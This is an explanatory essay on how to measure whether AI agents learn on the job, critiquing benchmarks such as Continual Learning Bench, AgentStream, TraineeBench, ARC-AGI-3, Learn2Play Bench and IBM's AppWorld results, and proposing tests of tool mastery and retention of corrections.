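Chance can also hide a large improvement. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 40% over the first 20 tasks and 60% over the last 20. With pass-or-fail marking, the standard error of the difference in a single run is about 15 points, so an unlucky run could easily show no improvement. Five runs in different orders reduce the standard error to about seven points, which is enough to detect the improvement but not to say much about its shape. Partial credit helps because it gets more information from each task.

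### Time and cost can improve when the score does not

The same formula works for hours or dollars, but the starting level is then above the plateau. These curves should have their own plots, because an agent may learn to reach the same result sooner.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, all five research agents settled on their solutions faster, on average, when they kept their state from earlier tasks. Keeping it gave them a lead of 24.0 points when they had used a quarter of their budget for a task, but only 1.2 points at the deadline. A tester who looked only at final scores would conclude that experience was nearly worthless, even though faster work is valuable to an employer who pays by the hour.

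Less effort doesn't always mean more skill, though. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data-analysis sessions, agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. According to the paper, this is because they explore and set up their code at the start, then increasingly rely on what they have built. Reusing code can save steps even when the code is wrong, so an agent that joined two tables incorrectly in the second request could take fewer steps in later requests while repeating the error.

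*LongDS-Bench* measured how much the accumulated code helped by wiping the code environment once, partway through, and comparing accuracy on the remaining requests with and without the wipe. The wipe helped in sessions where the agent had been doing badly and hurt in sessions where it had been doing well. This fits the idea that agents get stuck with their own mistakes, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The paper sorted sessions by their accuracy without the wipe, so the low-accuracy group includes some that were merely unlucky and would tend to do better on a second try even without a wipe.

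A time curve therefore has to be read alongside the score curve. Falling time is good evidence of learning if the score holds steady or rises, but if the score falls too, the agent may just be getting careless. Cost can rise even as time and score improve, because an agent that keeps its full history has more to read on each new task.

### What the order of the tasks does

If the easy expense claims come last, an agent that learns nothing will produce a rising curve. Shuffling the order between runs corrects for this, because each claim then comes early in some runs and late in others. It also shows how much the agent's success depends on which claims it sees first.

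The order of the tasks can change the result a great deal. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, including bug fixing, web research and telecom customer service. It tested five ways of storing experience on three models, with three random orders of the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a memory system called A-Mem scored 50.0% on the telecom tasks, plus or minus 36.2 points. Without any memory, it also scored 50%. Someone who had tried only one of the three orders might have reported that memory helped a lot or hurt a lot. Most of the spreads were much smaller, but many were still larger than the effect under study.

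Yan and colleagues also varied how the tasks were grouped. The agent worked through each benchmark separately with its own memory, through all six in sequence, or through all 300 tasks shuffled together. The average gains over the same model without memory were 1.37, 0.75 and 0.90 points, respectively. The first arrangement is the closest to a job in one workplace, and it produced a positive gain most often, in 34 of 45 runs. ACE, the playbook method from the June results, gained 2.28 points on separate benchmarks but lost 1.26 when the tasks were shuffled. ACE puts its whole playbook into the agent's input, so the agent sees advice about telephone customers while it fixes a bug. The three methods that look up only the relevant entries did best on the shuffled tasks.

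GPT-5.4's performance fell on average in all three arrangements. Yan and colleagues conclude that a weak model can't benefit from its experience, and suggest that its memory fills up with failed attempts. But the same model had a normalized gain of 8.6% on Continual Learning Bench with ACE, and more than twice that with its full history, so the difference between the streams is a likelier explanation. The agents in *AgentStream* were never told the correct answers, and some of their tasks were academic exam questions from dozens of disciplines, which have little of the shared structure that Continual Learning Bench requires.

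The baselines are another weak point. The paper reports no spread for them, and outside one benchmark, every baseline score is an even number, as a single pass over 50 tasks would produce. All five methods share the same baseline and the gains are about one point, so a slightly lucky run by GPT-5.4 without memory would make all five look harmful.

An average over the stream also doesn't show the shape of the curve. An average gain of 1.4 points over 50 tasks could equally come from an advantage that stayed at 1.4 points throughout or from one that grew steadily from zero to 2.8 points by the last task.

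Some tasks can't be shuffled because they depend on earlier ones. A bookkeeper can't close April's accounts before March's, and a repair to a program may build on an earlier repair. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) therefore keeps the tasks from each code repository in the order of the original changes. Its agents work through 500 tasks from twelve repositories four times per configuration, always in the same sequence. The repeats show how much the results vary by chance. But because task 400 always comes 400th, a better score on it than on task 100 could mean either that the agents learned or that the task is easier.

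When the task order has to stay fixed, the tester should fit the curve to the gain on each task, because a task's difficulty cancels out of its gain. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* measures growth this way on its synthetic streams by checking whether keeping state gives a larger gain on later tasks than on earlier ones. It found a pronounced and lasting gain on later tasks for several agents, but not for every model.

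Task number is also only a rough measure of experience. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a typical stream has five tasks for each of three skills, and the last task for each skill serves as the test. Of 54 tests, 18 came immediately after the previous task for the same skill, 24 after two other tasks, and 12 after five or ten. Two agents on their fifteenth task may therefore have had the same amount of practice at the skill being tested but very different opportunities to forget it. It is better to plot the score against the number of earlier tasks of the same kind and to record the gap since the last one separately.

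### A second day at the office

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents TraineeBench, a simulated company that comes closer to a workplace than a list of exam questions does. The agent works as an intern, with access to files, databases and simulated colleagues. The intern's duties include auditing transactions, attending meetings and planning advertising campaigns.

The tasks come from 181 human-written templates. For each task, a random generator fills in the names, files and numbers, so the intern can reuse a method but not an answer. The instructions leave out something essential, such as a password, a manual or a fact that only one colleague knows, and the intern has to look for it or ask. A scheduled meeting may interrupt other work, and a new assignment may come up only during the meeting. Each task has several checkpoints. The score is the share of checkpoints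 the intern passes on each task, averaged over its tasks.

For the learning test, Fu and colleagues created 50 scenarios with two to six tasks each and ran each scenario over two days. On the second day, the intern got the same types of task in the same order, with new details. In between, it found out which checkpoints it had missed. A harness called MUSE then had the model reflect on its work and write down lessons for the next day. The January 2026 paper reports these checkpoint scores:

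| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 |

Both models did worse after a day's experience. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the content of the notes. The intern wrote lessons about the checkpoints it had missed, but on the second day it often missed different ones. It had missed few checkpoints on easy tasks, so it had few lessons, and these could mislead it. It had more to learn from on hard tasks, where it improved slightly.

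This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is too weak to establish it. Nobody ran the second day without the notes, so the new details may have made the tasks harder. GPT-4o averaged 0.38 in the paper's main test, on different scenarios and without MUSE, and 0.42 on the first day here. Since its scores differed by four points with no learning involved, a fall of six points is weaker evidence. There is also something wrong with DeepSeek-R1's scores for the second day. Its overall score of 0.33 is higher than both its easy and hard scores, which is impossible if the overall score is an ordinary average of the two.

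The choice of models also limits the result. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and Fu and colleagues picked these two models for their middling performance. In the main test, GPT-4o completed 13% of its tasks, compared with 35% for Gemini 3 Flash and 45% for GLM-5, a Chinese open model. Neither of the stronger models was included in the learning test. That test also covered only two days, and two data points are too few to show the shape of a learning curve.

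A side experiment suggests that GPT-4o could do most of the work once it had the right information, but struggled to find that information or write it down usefully. On a set of hard tasks, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 as people gave it increasingly explicit hints about strategy. Several rounds of writing its own lessons had added only 0.04. Some of the hints probably went well beyond what even a good employee would have worked out on the first day, so 0.83 is not a fair target for learning.

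Performance may also decline over longer series. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues under review for the ICLR 2027 machine learning conference. *No Reset* turns two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carry over. Agents that did well on isolated tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences. Voss gives no figures from the paper, so the size of the decline is unclear.

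A falling performance curve has at least two possible causes. The agent's growing history may confuse it, or the agent may have damaged its own workplace. If it overwrites a price list in task 3 and needs that list in task 9, it fails even if it has forgotten nothing. A tester can separate the two causes by running the later tasks twice more, once with the agent's notes and a clean set of files, and once with the altered files and no notes.

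To counter the decline, Froger and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to whole sequences of tasks, so that training accounts for the later consequences of the model's earlier actions. According to Voss, this made agents more reliable, and the improvement carried over to new types of tasks without further training. If the result holds up, part of the decline comes from training models on isolated tasks, which developers can change.

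### Five levels and the tasks that survive them

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an October benchmark, covers far more kinds of work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for 89 job roles. Each task is a ladder of five assignments, called levels, in the same job. In one ladder, an engineer looks after an open-source processor design:

1. List what would change if the team moved to the latest version, and which bug fixes affect its chip.
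2. Use that list to find out why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings.
3. Adapt the fixes to the old design and show that nothing else has changed.
4. Get the patched design through a security review.
5. Write a notice about the bugs for customers who already have the chips.

The agent reaches a level only by passing the one before it. When it fails a level for good, the remaining levels count as failures and it moves on to the next ladder. It works through all 120 ladders in a fixed order. Within a ladder, its files and the records in its simulated applications carry over from one level to the next. Both reset when a new ladder begins. The model's weights never change, but the agent keeps any notes and skills its harness has saved from earlier ladders.

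A level has 27 criteria on average, and the agent must satisfy all of them to pass. In the first trial, the agent gets one submission per level. In the second, if a submission fails, the agent is told the general category of the mistake and may revise once.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best among the 17 combinations of harness and model. It passed 42.17% of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.67% with a revision allowed, and it finished 28 of the 120 ladders in the second trial. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex each passed 33.17%. With a revision allowed, the same six models averaged 28.17% in the Hermes-Agent harness and 16.75% in OpenClaw, so a harness update in the middle of a stream could change a learning curve more than most learning would.

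Plotting the results against the five levels gives a very misleading learning curve, even though the later levels build on the earlier ones and so seem like a natural horizontal axis. Here are the one-submission results for Opus 5, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Level | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Share of all 120 | Share of those that reached it |
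|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 95 | 79.17% | 79% |
| 2 | 95 | 59 | 49.17% | 62% |
| 3 | 59 | 45 | 37.50% | 76% |
| 4 | 45 | 30 | 25.00% | 67% |
| 5 | 30 | 24 | 20.00% | 80% |

The share of all 120 ladders falls steeply, but this doesn't show that the agent gets worse as the job goes on. A ladder that has dropped out never comes back, so the share can only fall or stay level. It would fall even if the agent improved a great deal at every step.

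Dividing by the number of ladders that reached each level removes this problem and gives an uneven series that ends about where it began. It would be just as wrong to conclude from this that the agent learned nothing, or that the last step, from 67% to 80%, shows a late improvement. The 80% figure comes from 30 ladders, so its standard error is about seven points. In the second trial, the series is 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%, which falls at the last step.

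The series is also distorted because a ladder drops out when the agent fails a level. Suppose an agent never learns, and passes each level with a probability of 90% in half of the ladders and 50% in the other half. It passes 70% of the first levels. The hard ladders drop out faster, so by the fifth level nearly all of those left are easy, and the agent passes 87% of them, a rise of 17 points.

Difficulty has the opposite effect. Later levels are harder by design, and their checklists are also longer. In the processor ladder, the checklist grows from 25 criteria at level 1 to 36 at level 5. If an agent has a 99% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it will pass level 1 78% of the time and level 5 70% of the time, even though its work is equally good on both. The real results combine the effects of survival, difficulty, chance and perhaps learning, and these figures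 alone are not enough to separate them.

The strict rule also makes marking errors matter more than they would if the test gave partial credit. An AI grader decides whether the work meets each criterion, and it agreed with human judges on 96.86% of criteria in a sample. Its errors can't be spread evenly and independently across criteria, because a flawless submission with 27 criteria would then pass only 42% of the time, and Opus 5 passed 79% of the first levels.

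The second trial doesn't measure learning across tasks either. The median system passed 5.33 percentage points more levels with a revision than without, but any system should do better with a second chance and a hint. One system, DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw, passed fewer levels with the second chance, 10.00% against 11.33%. The trials were separate runs, so the most likely reason is luck, though lessons from the feedback could also have hurt its performance later in the stream. Revision also raised the cost of the Opus 5 run from $411 to $721, for 33 more levels.

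According to the paper, finding out what the agents gained from earlier tasks would require a matched run that resets the harness before each ladder. It would be most useful to compare the two runs' level 1 results in the order the ladders appear in the stream. Every agent attempts all 120 first levels, so survival can't affect these results. If the agent that keeps its memory pulled further ahead of the reset agent from ladder to ladder, that would be a learning curve.

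Even then, the curve would mostly show improvement in general office skills, such as handling the simulated applications, because with 89 roles in 120 ladders, an agent rarely gets the same job twice. Learning within one workplace can only happen inside a ladder, so a reset between ladders wouldn't affect it.

The benchmark could help with this because it lets a tester start an agent at any level, with prepared files standing in for the earlier work. A tester could have an agent attempt the first three levels of every ladder, starting each level from prepared files whether or not it had passed the one before. The agent would then take level 4 twice from the same prepared files, once with its notes from the first three levels and once without them. All 120 ladders would stay in the comparison, the difficulty would be the same for both attempts, and any difference beyond chance would come from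 what the agent had learned about that job.

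## Measuring how fast an agent masters unfamiliar tools

Much of what a new employee learns in her first weeks is software, such as the firm's booking system or a spreadsheet with column names that only a former employee understood. Tools make good test material because an action usually either works or fails, so scoring doesn't depend on taste. But language models have been trained on the manuals for most public software. An agent that handles a popular accounting package well on its first day is using what it learned in training, so its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a package that only one firm uses.

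### Keeping prior knowledge out

Prior knowledge can leak into a test even when the testers are careful. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests of learning ability, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its older puzzles are colored grids, which a model receives as grids of numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the instructions didn't mention the test or the colors, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model had evidently seen a lot of this material in training.

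The surest precaution is to write private software for the test. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games in its newest test private. To check that two games differ, it asks whether one program could solve both in at most half the length of two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar.

Renaming things takes less work. But if a tester changes `price` to `prc` in an ordinary database, a capable model will infer the meaning, and even a meaningless name leaves the underlying logic familiar. Altered conventions are harder to guess because prior knowledge points to the wrong answer. If one table stores prices in dollars and another in cents, an agent that assumes dollars everywhere will misread the second table by a factor of 100 until it corrects for the difference.

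None of this guarantees that the tool is new to the model, so the tester should check. Before the agent uses the tool, the tester can ask it what each function does and how many results a search returns by default, then change any detail it gets right more often than guessing would explain. The stateless run provides a similar check throughout the test, since its score reflects everything the agent already knew.

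A tester can also make the tools too unfamiliar. Real workplace software resembles other software, and an experienced bookkeeper is valuable partly because she learns a new package faster after using similar ones. An agent can't draw on such experience in a test made entirely of arbitrary rules, so it will usually learn more slowly there than it would with a real firm's tools.

### What to count

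| Measure | What the tester counts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to first success | Tries until the agent completes a given type of task | A lucky success |
| Errors per task | Calls that the tool rejects, plus wrong results that it accepts | Wrong results that nobody notices |
| Actions compared with a human's | A person's actions divided by the agent's, both new to the tool | An unusually good or bad group of people |
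| Recovery | Tasks after a change in the tool until the score returns to its old level | A new version that is harder to use |

Requiring two successes in a row on different data reduces the role of luck. If an agent never masters a tool, that failure has to stay in the results, perhaps recorded as "more than 20 attempts". If the tester drops the failures, an agent that learns half the tools in three attempts each and never learns the rest will look better than one that learns every tool in five.

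Measuring recovery also requires a comparison. Suppose an agent usually needs three database queries to answer a question, but needs nine for the next question after the firm changes its database. The new database may be harder to use, or the agent's old notes may be misleading it. To find out, the tester can start a second copy of the agent, with no history, at the moment of the change. If the new copy needs six queries for the same question, the experienced agent's history is adding three queries. If the new copy needs twelve, the history is still helping, even though the experienced agent's performance has dropped sharply.

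### Forty questions about an unknown database

The database stream in Continual Learning Bench uses several of these ideas. Asawa and colleagues built a ten-table database from real data on 150,000 Amazon products in three categories and their reviews. They gave the tables and columns obscure names, so the electronics reviews are in `g2_reviews`, where `vrf` marks a verified purchase. Electronics prices are in cents, while the others are in dollars. A decoy column contains out-of-date average ratings and has values for only 30% of office products.

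The agent gets 40 questions in plain English, one at a time, and no description of the database. It can send up to 15 exploratory queries per question before it answers. A correct answer earns

reward = 1 − queries used ÷ 15

At first, an agent may need 12 queries to find the right tables and learn how they store data, for a score of 1 − 12/15 = 0.2. If it remembers this, a similar question later may take only 3 queries, for a score of 0.8. The agent scores zero if it answers wrongly or exceeds the 15-query limit.

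Wrong answers must score zero, because otherwise an agent could earn full marks by guessing immediately. But a correct answer that took all 15 queries also scores zero, so the score can't distinguish it from a wrong answer. As in the codebase stream, the official maximum is practically unattainable, because earning 40 points would require making no queries. An agent that answered every question correctly with one query each would earn 37.3.

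The rule also discourages double-checking. An agent that is 95% sure of its answer after three queries can expect a score of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 if it answers at once. A fourth query that made it certain would lower its expected score to 0.73. Most office workers would run the extra query, particularly if the number was going into a budget.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did best, scoring 22.1 points, compared with 8.2 when it started fresh on every question. If every answer had been correct, the agent would have gone from about 12 queries per question to just under 7, but the actual mix of queries and errors was probably different. Asawa and colleagues also compared fresh starts with keeping the same model's full history. They found that the reward often fell to zero when the model started fresh, so much of the gain came from avoiding failures. To tell whether an agent became faster or more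 accurate, a tester has to report queries and errors separately.

The fact-extracting system Mem0 came second with 17.2 points, compared with 13.9 for full history on the same GPT-5.4 model. The difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense that a fact store would do well here, because a database's layout consists of separate facts that are easy to write down.

### When the database changes

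After question 20, a migration changes parts of the database. Some changes are obvious, such as when it renames one table and queries to the old name fail. Others cause no error. For example, the electronics table gains a column with updated prices but keeps the old price column, so an agent that still uses the old column gets a plausible but outdated price.

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly struggled to revise early false beliefs, even after learning that their answers were wrong. This matters more than a slow start, which wastes queries, because an agent that is sure of the wrong price column will keep producing wrong figures quickly and with few queries.

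The published totals cover all 40 questions, so they mix recovery with learning the original database. However, the benchmark does split gain into stability and plasticity across all its streams. Stability counts only the first task under each new set of conditions, when the agent can draw only on older experience. Plasticity counts the tasks after that. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stable gains, while ACE and full history on GPT-5.4 had almost none.

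For the database, though, this is a weak measure of recovery. The migration happens once, so the stability part depends on question 21 and question 1, which the agent answers with no experience. Comparing the experienced agent with a newcomer on all of the last 20 questions would show much more about recovery.

### Games without instructions

Unlike Continual Learning Bench, ARC-AGI-3 has human scores for comparison and gives the player no instructions. It consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player has a few keys and, in some games, can click on a cell. The player has to work out what the keys do and how to win by trying things and watching what changes, then plan a way to reach the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so it helps to remember them.

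The score compares the agent's actions with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who finished the level:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1%, although the testers stop an agent at five times the human median. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. An agent that matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and then gets stuck on level 4 scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25%.

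Because of the squaring, an agent can solve many levels and still get a low score. An agent that finished every level with three times the human number of actions would score only 11%. The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

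When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score comes from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's private reasoning between actions and compress long histories. With this harness and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

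OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The company has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's tests of Astra on private games also suggest that the official harness lowers scores.

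Comparing the two harnesses is close to a controlled test of memory, because the model, its weights and the games are the same and the main difference is how much information the agent keeps from one action to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. The same article warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score in that harness, which was 62.7%.

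### What fast learning in a short game implies

Astra's result is evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn new things from its own actions. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer steps than a typical person who finished them. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote software for a maze game, starting with a program to find routes and adding others for combat and moving patrols as it met them. Mowshowitz's answer to the saxophone example depends on agents being able to do this.

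Most of Patel's objection still applies. He already accepted that models learn within a session, and an ARC game is a short session. People finish most of the games in a few minutes, and the designers aimed for about 20 minutes at most. The rules never change during a game, and each game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. We also can't tell from the score whether an agent that mastered an office tool on Monday would have to relearn it on Tuesday.

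Keeping the games private doesn't rule out practice, because a developer can generate huge numbers of similar games and train on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, whether on purpose or not. A model trained this way might learn new grid games very quickly and still be slow to learn a booking system.

### Learning from one attempt to the next

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether agents carry what they learn from one attempt to the next. It has 20 text games with invented rules, some deliberately perverse. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. Agents play 15 of the games five times each and the five hardest ten times each. The hardest games count triple. Each score is a percentage of a reference score for that game.

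The main measure of learning is the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average on the first two or three. Li and colleagues call this learning gain, although it doesn't compare a stateful run with a stateless one. They also ran a control that wiped the agent's memory after every attempt.

| Model | Improvement, memory wiped | Improvement, full records kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
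| Kimi K3 | +0.3 | +16.9 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | +11.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.1 | +5.9 | 6.0 |

All three models improved only with memory, which is good evidence that experience made the difference. The control also checks for prior knowledge. Opus 5 averaged 36.6 with its memory wiped, so it could get more than a third of the reference score from general ability and what it learned within a single attempt.

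On Kimi K3, keeping complete records beat four methods that condense experience into lessons, workflows or new instructions. The results for Opus 5 were mixed. EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt, had higher peak and average scores than keeping complete records but improved less.

One EvoTest run shows how condensing can go wrong. In a game about fusing gems, the agent combined jade with opal and got slag. Its rewritten instructions then banned every fusion of higher-tier gems, including ones it had never tried, and its score stuck at 83 out of a possible 791. Li and colleagues say this case doesn't prove that condensing lowers scores in general. But it is the same kind of failure as in the database task, where agents kept believing a false conclusion they had reached early on.

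The harness mattered here too. Opus 5 improved by 27.1 points in Claude Code, compared with 21.3 in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

Li and colleagues also report that the best people beat the best agents, with an average peak score of 84.3 against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the human figure uses only the best of 21 to 30 students for each game, while the agent's figure is an average over three trials. The average participant peaked at 43.6 and improved by 10.4 points. Ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode peaked higher and improved more. The students could not use code, which some agents did, but the average participant is still a more useful comparison for a firm, because it can't hire the best person for each tool it uses.

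In half of the games, the characters, menus or other details change between attempts while the rules stay the same. This is closer to using a tool at work, where the details of a task rarely repeat exactly. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when these games repeated exactly, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. In the office game, Opus 5 applied a rule learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. A weaker model could miss the rule entirely. In one run, GPT-5 Mini had to choose dishes for a fussy king, and in three of its five attempts it served the first item on the menu at every banquet, even though the king had rejected some of the dishes listed first.

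### IBM's 8.9 points on AppWorld

Companies that sell memory systems make similar claims. IBM says that its ALTK-Evolve software, which turns an agent's past work into reusable guidelines, lets an agent learn on the job "one task at a time". As evidence, it cites an improvement of 8.9 percentage points on the AppWorld benchmark, and 14.2 points on the hardest tasks. AppWorld simulates nine apps, including email, payments and shopping, which an agent operates by writing programs that can call any of 457 functions. The 8.9 points are the increase in the share of scenarios completed. Each scenario groups several variants of a task, and the agent must complete them all for the scenario to count.

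The models were probably already familiar with tools like these, since AppWorld dates from 2024 and its apps do ordinary things. For a later paper, *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, members of the same IBM group (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) read hundreds of records of agents at work. They concluded that the failures rarely came from gaps in knowledge of the functions, but from careless use, such as mishandling results that came in several pages. Fixing such lapses is useful, but it doesn't show how fast an agent masters a tool it has never seen.

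The control is harder to judge because IBM's announcement omits the model, baseline and number of tasks. The group's papers give more detail but different figures. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, report improvements of up to 14.3 points, and 28.5 on complex tasks. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) also reports 14.3 points and describes a proper control, in which the same GPT-4.1 agent attempted the test tasks with and without guidelines drawn from a separate set of practice tasks. With the guidelines, completed scenarios rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, but completed tasks rose only from 69.6% to 73.2%.

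The test set has 168 tasks, and the percentages are consistent with 56 scenarios, so the agent completed six more tasks and eight more scenarios. If the advertised 8.9 points come from the same set, they amount to five scenarios. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, because roughly 32 of the 168 tasks changed between pass and fail when they repeated identical runs. IBM's 8.9-point improvement may well be real, but establishing that would take repeated runs.

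The later paper has stronger evidence for some models. With all 191 of its guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of tasks, up from 79.8%, a gain of 16 tasks. GLM-5 didn't improve. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines and to 55.4% with a selection of about 29, though Jayaram and colleagues compared such setups on the test tasks themselves, which inflates the best one's score. In all these runs the guidelines were complete before the test began, so the results show that experience can transfer to new tasks in the same apps, but not that an agent keeps improving from one task to the next.

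One guideline did concern a quirk of the tools, and it was wrong. It told the agent to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer results than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it took the first page for the last and missed everything after it. The guideline had a lot of support because the system counted how often a lesson recurred, and this one had come up in several earlier runs. The system could not detect that the lesson was false, so the researchers rewrote the guideline by hand.

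A tester could use quirks like this to turn AppWorld into a test of unfamiliar tools. The tester would give each app new function names and its own page size and date format, after checking that the agent couldn't guess them. Halfway through, the page sizes would change without any error message. The tester would then count how many tasks the agent needed to notice the missing results and correct its own guideline, and how many a newcomer needed to learn the new page sizes.

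## Measuring whether feedback is kept over weeks

A firm that corrects how its new bookkeeper converts foreign invoices expects her to remember the correction. An agent may follow the same correction for the rest of the day and ignore it a month later. This is easy to miss in a learning curve, because an agent can stop following particular corrections while its average score rises.

### Giving a correction once

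A retention test tracks about 20 corrections to see whether the agent still follows them weeks later. For example, after the agent enters a euro invoice from a German supplier, its boss might say that the firm uses the exchange rate on the invoice date, not the payment date.

1. Choose corrections that concern the firm's own habits, so that general knowledge doesn't give the agent the answer.
2. Give each correction once, in the course of ordinary work.
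3. Let the agent continue with other work, and never repeat the corrections.
4. After 1, 7 and 28 days, copy the agent together with its persistent state, test the copies and delete them.
5. Give the same tests to a copy that never received the corrections.

Testing a copy of the agent and then deleting the copy leaves the original unchanged, so the day 1 test doesn't serve as practice for day 7, as it would with a person. Each of the four measures below should use its own copy, because asking an agent about exchange rates reminds it of the rule.

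| Measure | Test for the exchange-rate correction | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ask which rate the firm uses for foreign invoices | The agent names the rate on the invoice date |
| Unprompted use | Put another euro invoice among the day's work | It uses that rate without a reminder |
| Transfer | Add a yen invoice from a Japanese supplier | It uses that rate here too |
| Restraint | Add an employee's travel claim, which the firm's handbook converts at the card company's rate | It leaves the correction out |

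A report has to show all four measures together, because even a bad agent can score perfectly on some of them. An agent that ignores every correction gets a perfect score for restraint, and one that applies every correction everywhere gets perfect scores for use and transfer.

The boss should also change her mind about a few corrections, preferably by replacing the old rule with a new one. On day 10, for example, she could replace the exchange-rate rule with the average rate for the month. On day 28, an agent that forgot everything will use the payment date, one that remembers only the old correction will use the invoice date, and one that remembers the new rule will use the monthly average. Withdrawing the rule would be a weaker test, because an agent that correctly went back to the payment date would look the same as one that had forgotten the whole conversation.

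Two benchmarks test something similar. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) checks whether an assistant's answers avoid memories that later conversations have made invalid. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) checks the agent's actions, so an agent that can state the latest value but acts on an old one fails.

### Eighteen recalled, eleven applied

Suppose that after 28 days an agent can state 18 of the 20 corrections it was given, but follows only 11 of the 20 in its work. Its recall is 90% and its unprompted use is 55%. If it can state all 11 that it follows, it has lost two corrections and can state another seven that it doesn't apply.

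Better storage or search might recover the two lost corrections, but it wouldn't help with the other seven, which the agent can already find when asked. Those need a reminder of the rule at the right moment, such as a checklist that runs before the agent enters an invoice. The agent would score 90% on a test made only of questions, and the test would miss most of the failures its boss is complaining about.

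The tester should record whether the agent recalled and applied each correction, because the totals don't show how many corrections were both recalled and applied. If an agent recalls 18 of 20 corrections and applies 11, as few as nine could be in both groups. An agent might apply a correction it can't state, for example by running a program it saved.

The agent's score also needs to be compared with the control copy's. If the copy, which never received the corrections, gets three of the 20 cases right by luck, the corrections account for only eight of the agent's 11 successes. That is 47% of the 17 successes they could have added. With only 20 corrections, an observed 11 successes is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, so the test is too imprecise to rank this agent below one that applied 14.

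*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases of both failures. One agent had bought a compact soundbar, which ruled out a low-profile wall mount for the television. When it later went to buy the mount, its memory search didn't return the soundbar purchase, and it bought a low-profile mount. Another agent had to book a breakfast priced within 10% of a fellow traveler's $48 lunch. It had the whole history in its input, including the lunch price, but chose a $19 breakfast.

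### What happens to an agent in 28 days

Unlike people, an agent with fixed weights doesn't forget just because time passes. If someone switches it off for 28 days and restarts it with the same model and files, it will be exactly as it was, so a delay matters only because of what happens during it.

The most obvious reason an agent loses feedback is the work it does afterward. New tasks fill its input and push out older text, and they also add newer examples that may contradict the feedback.

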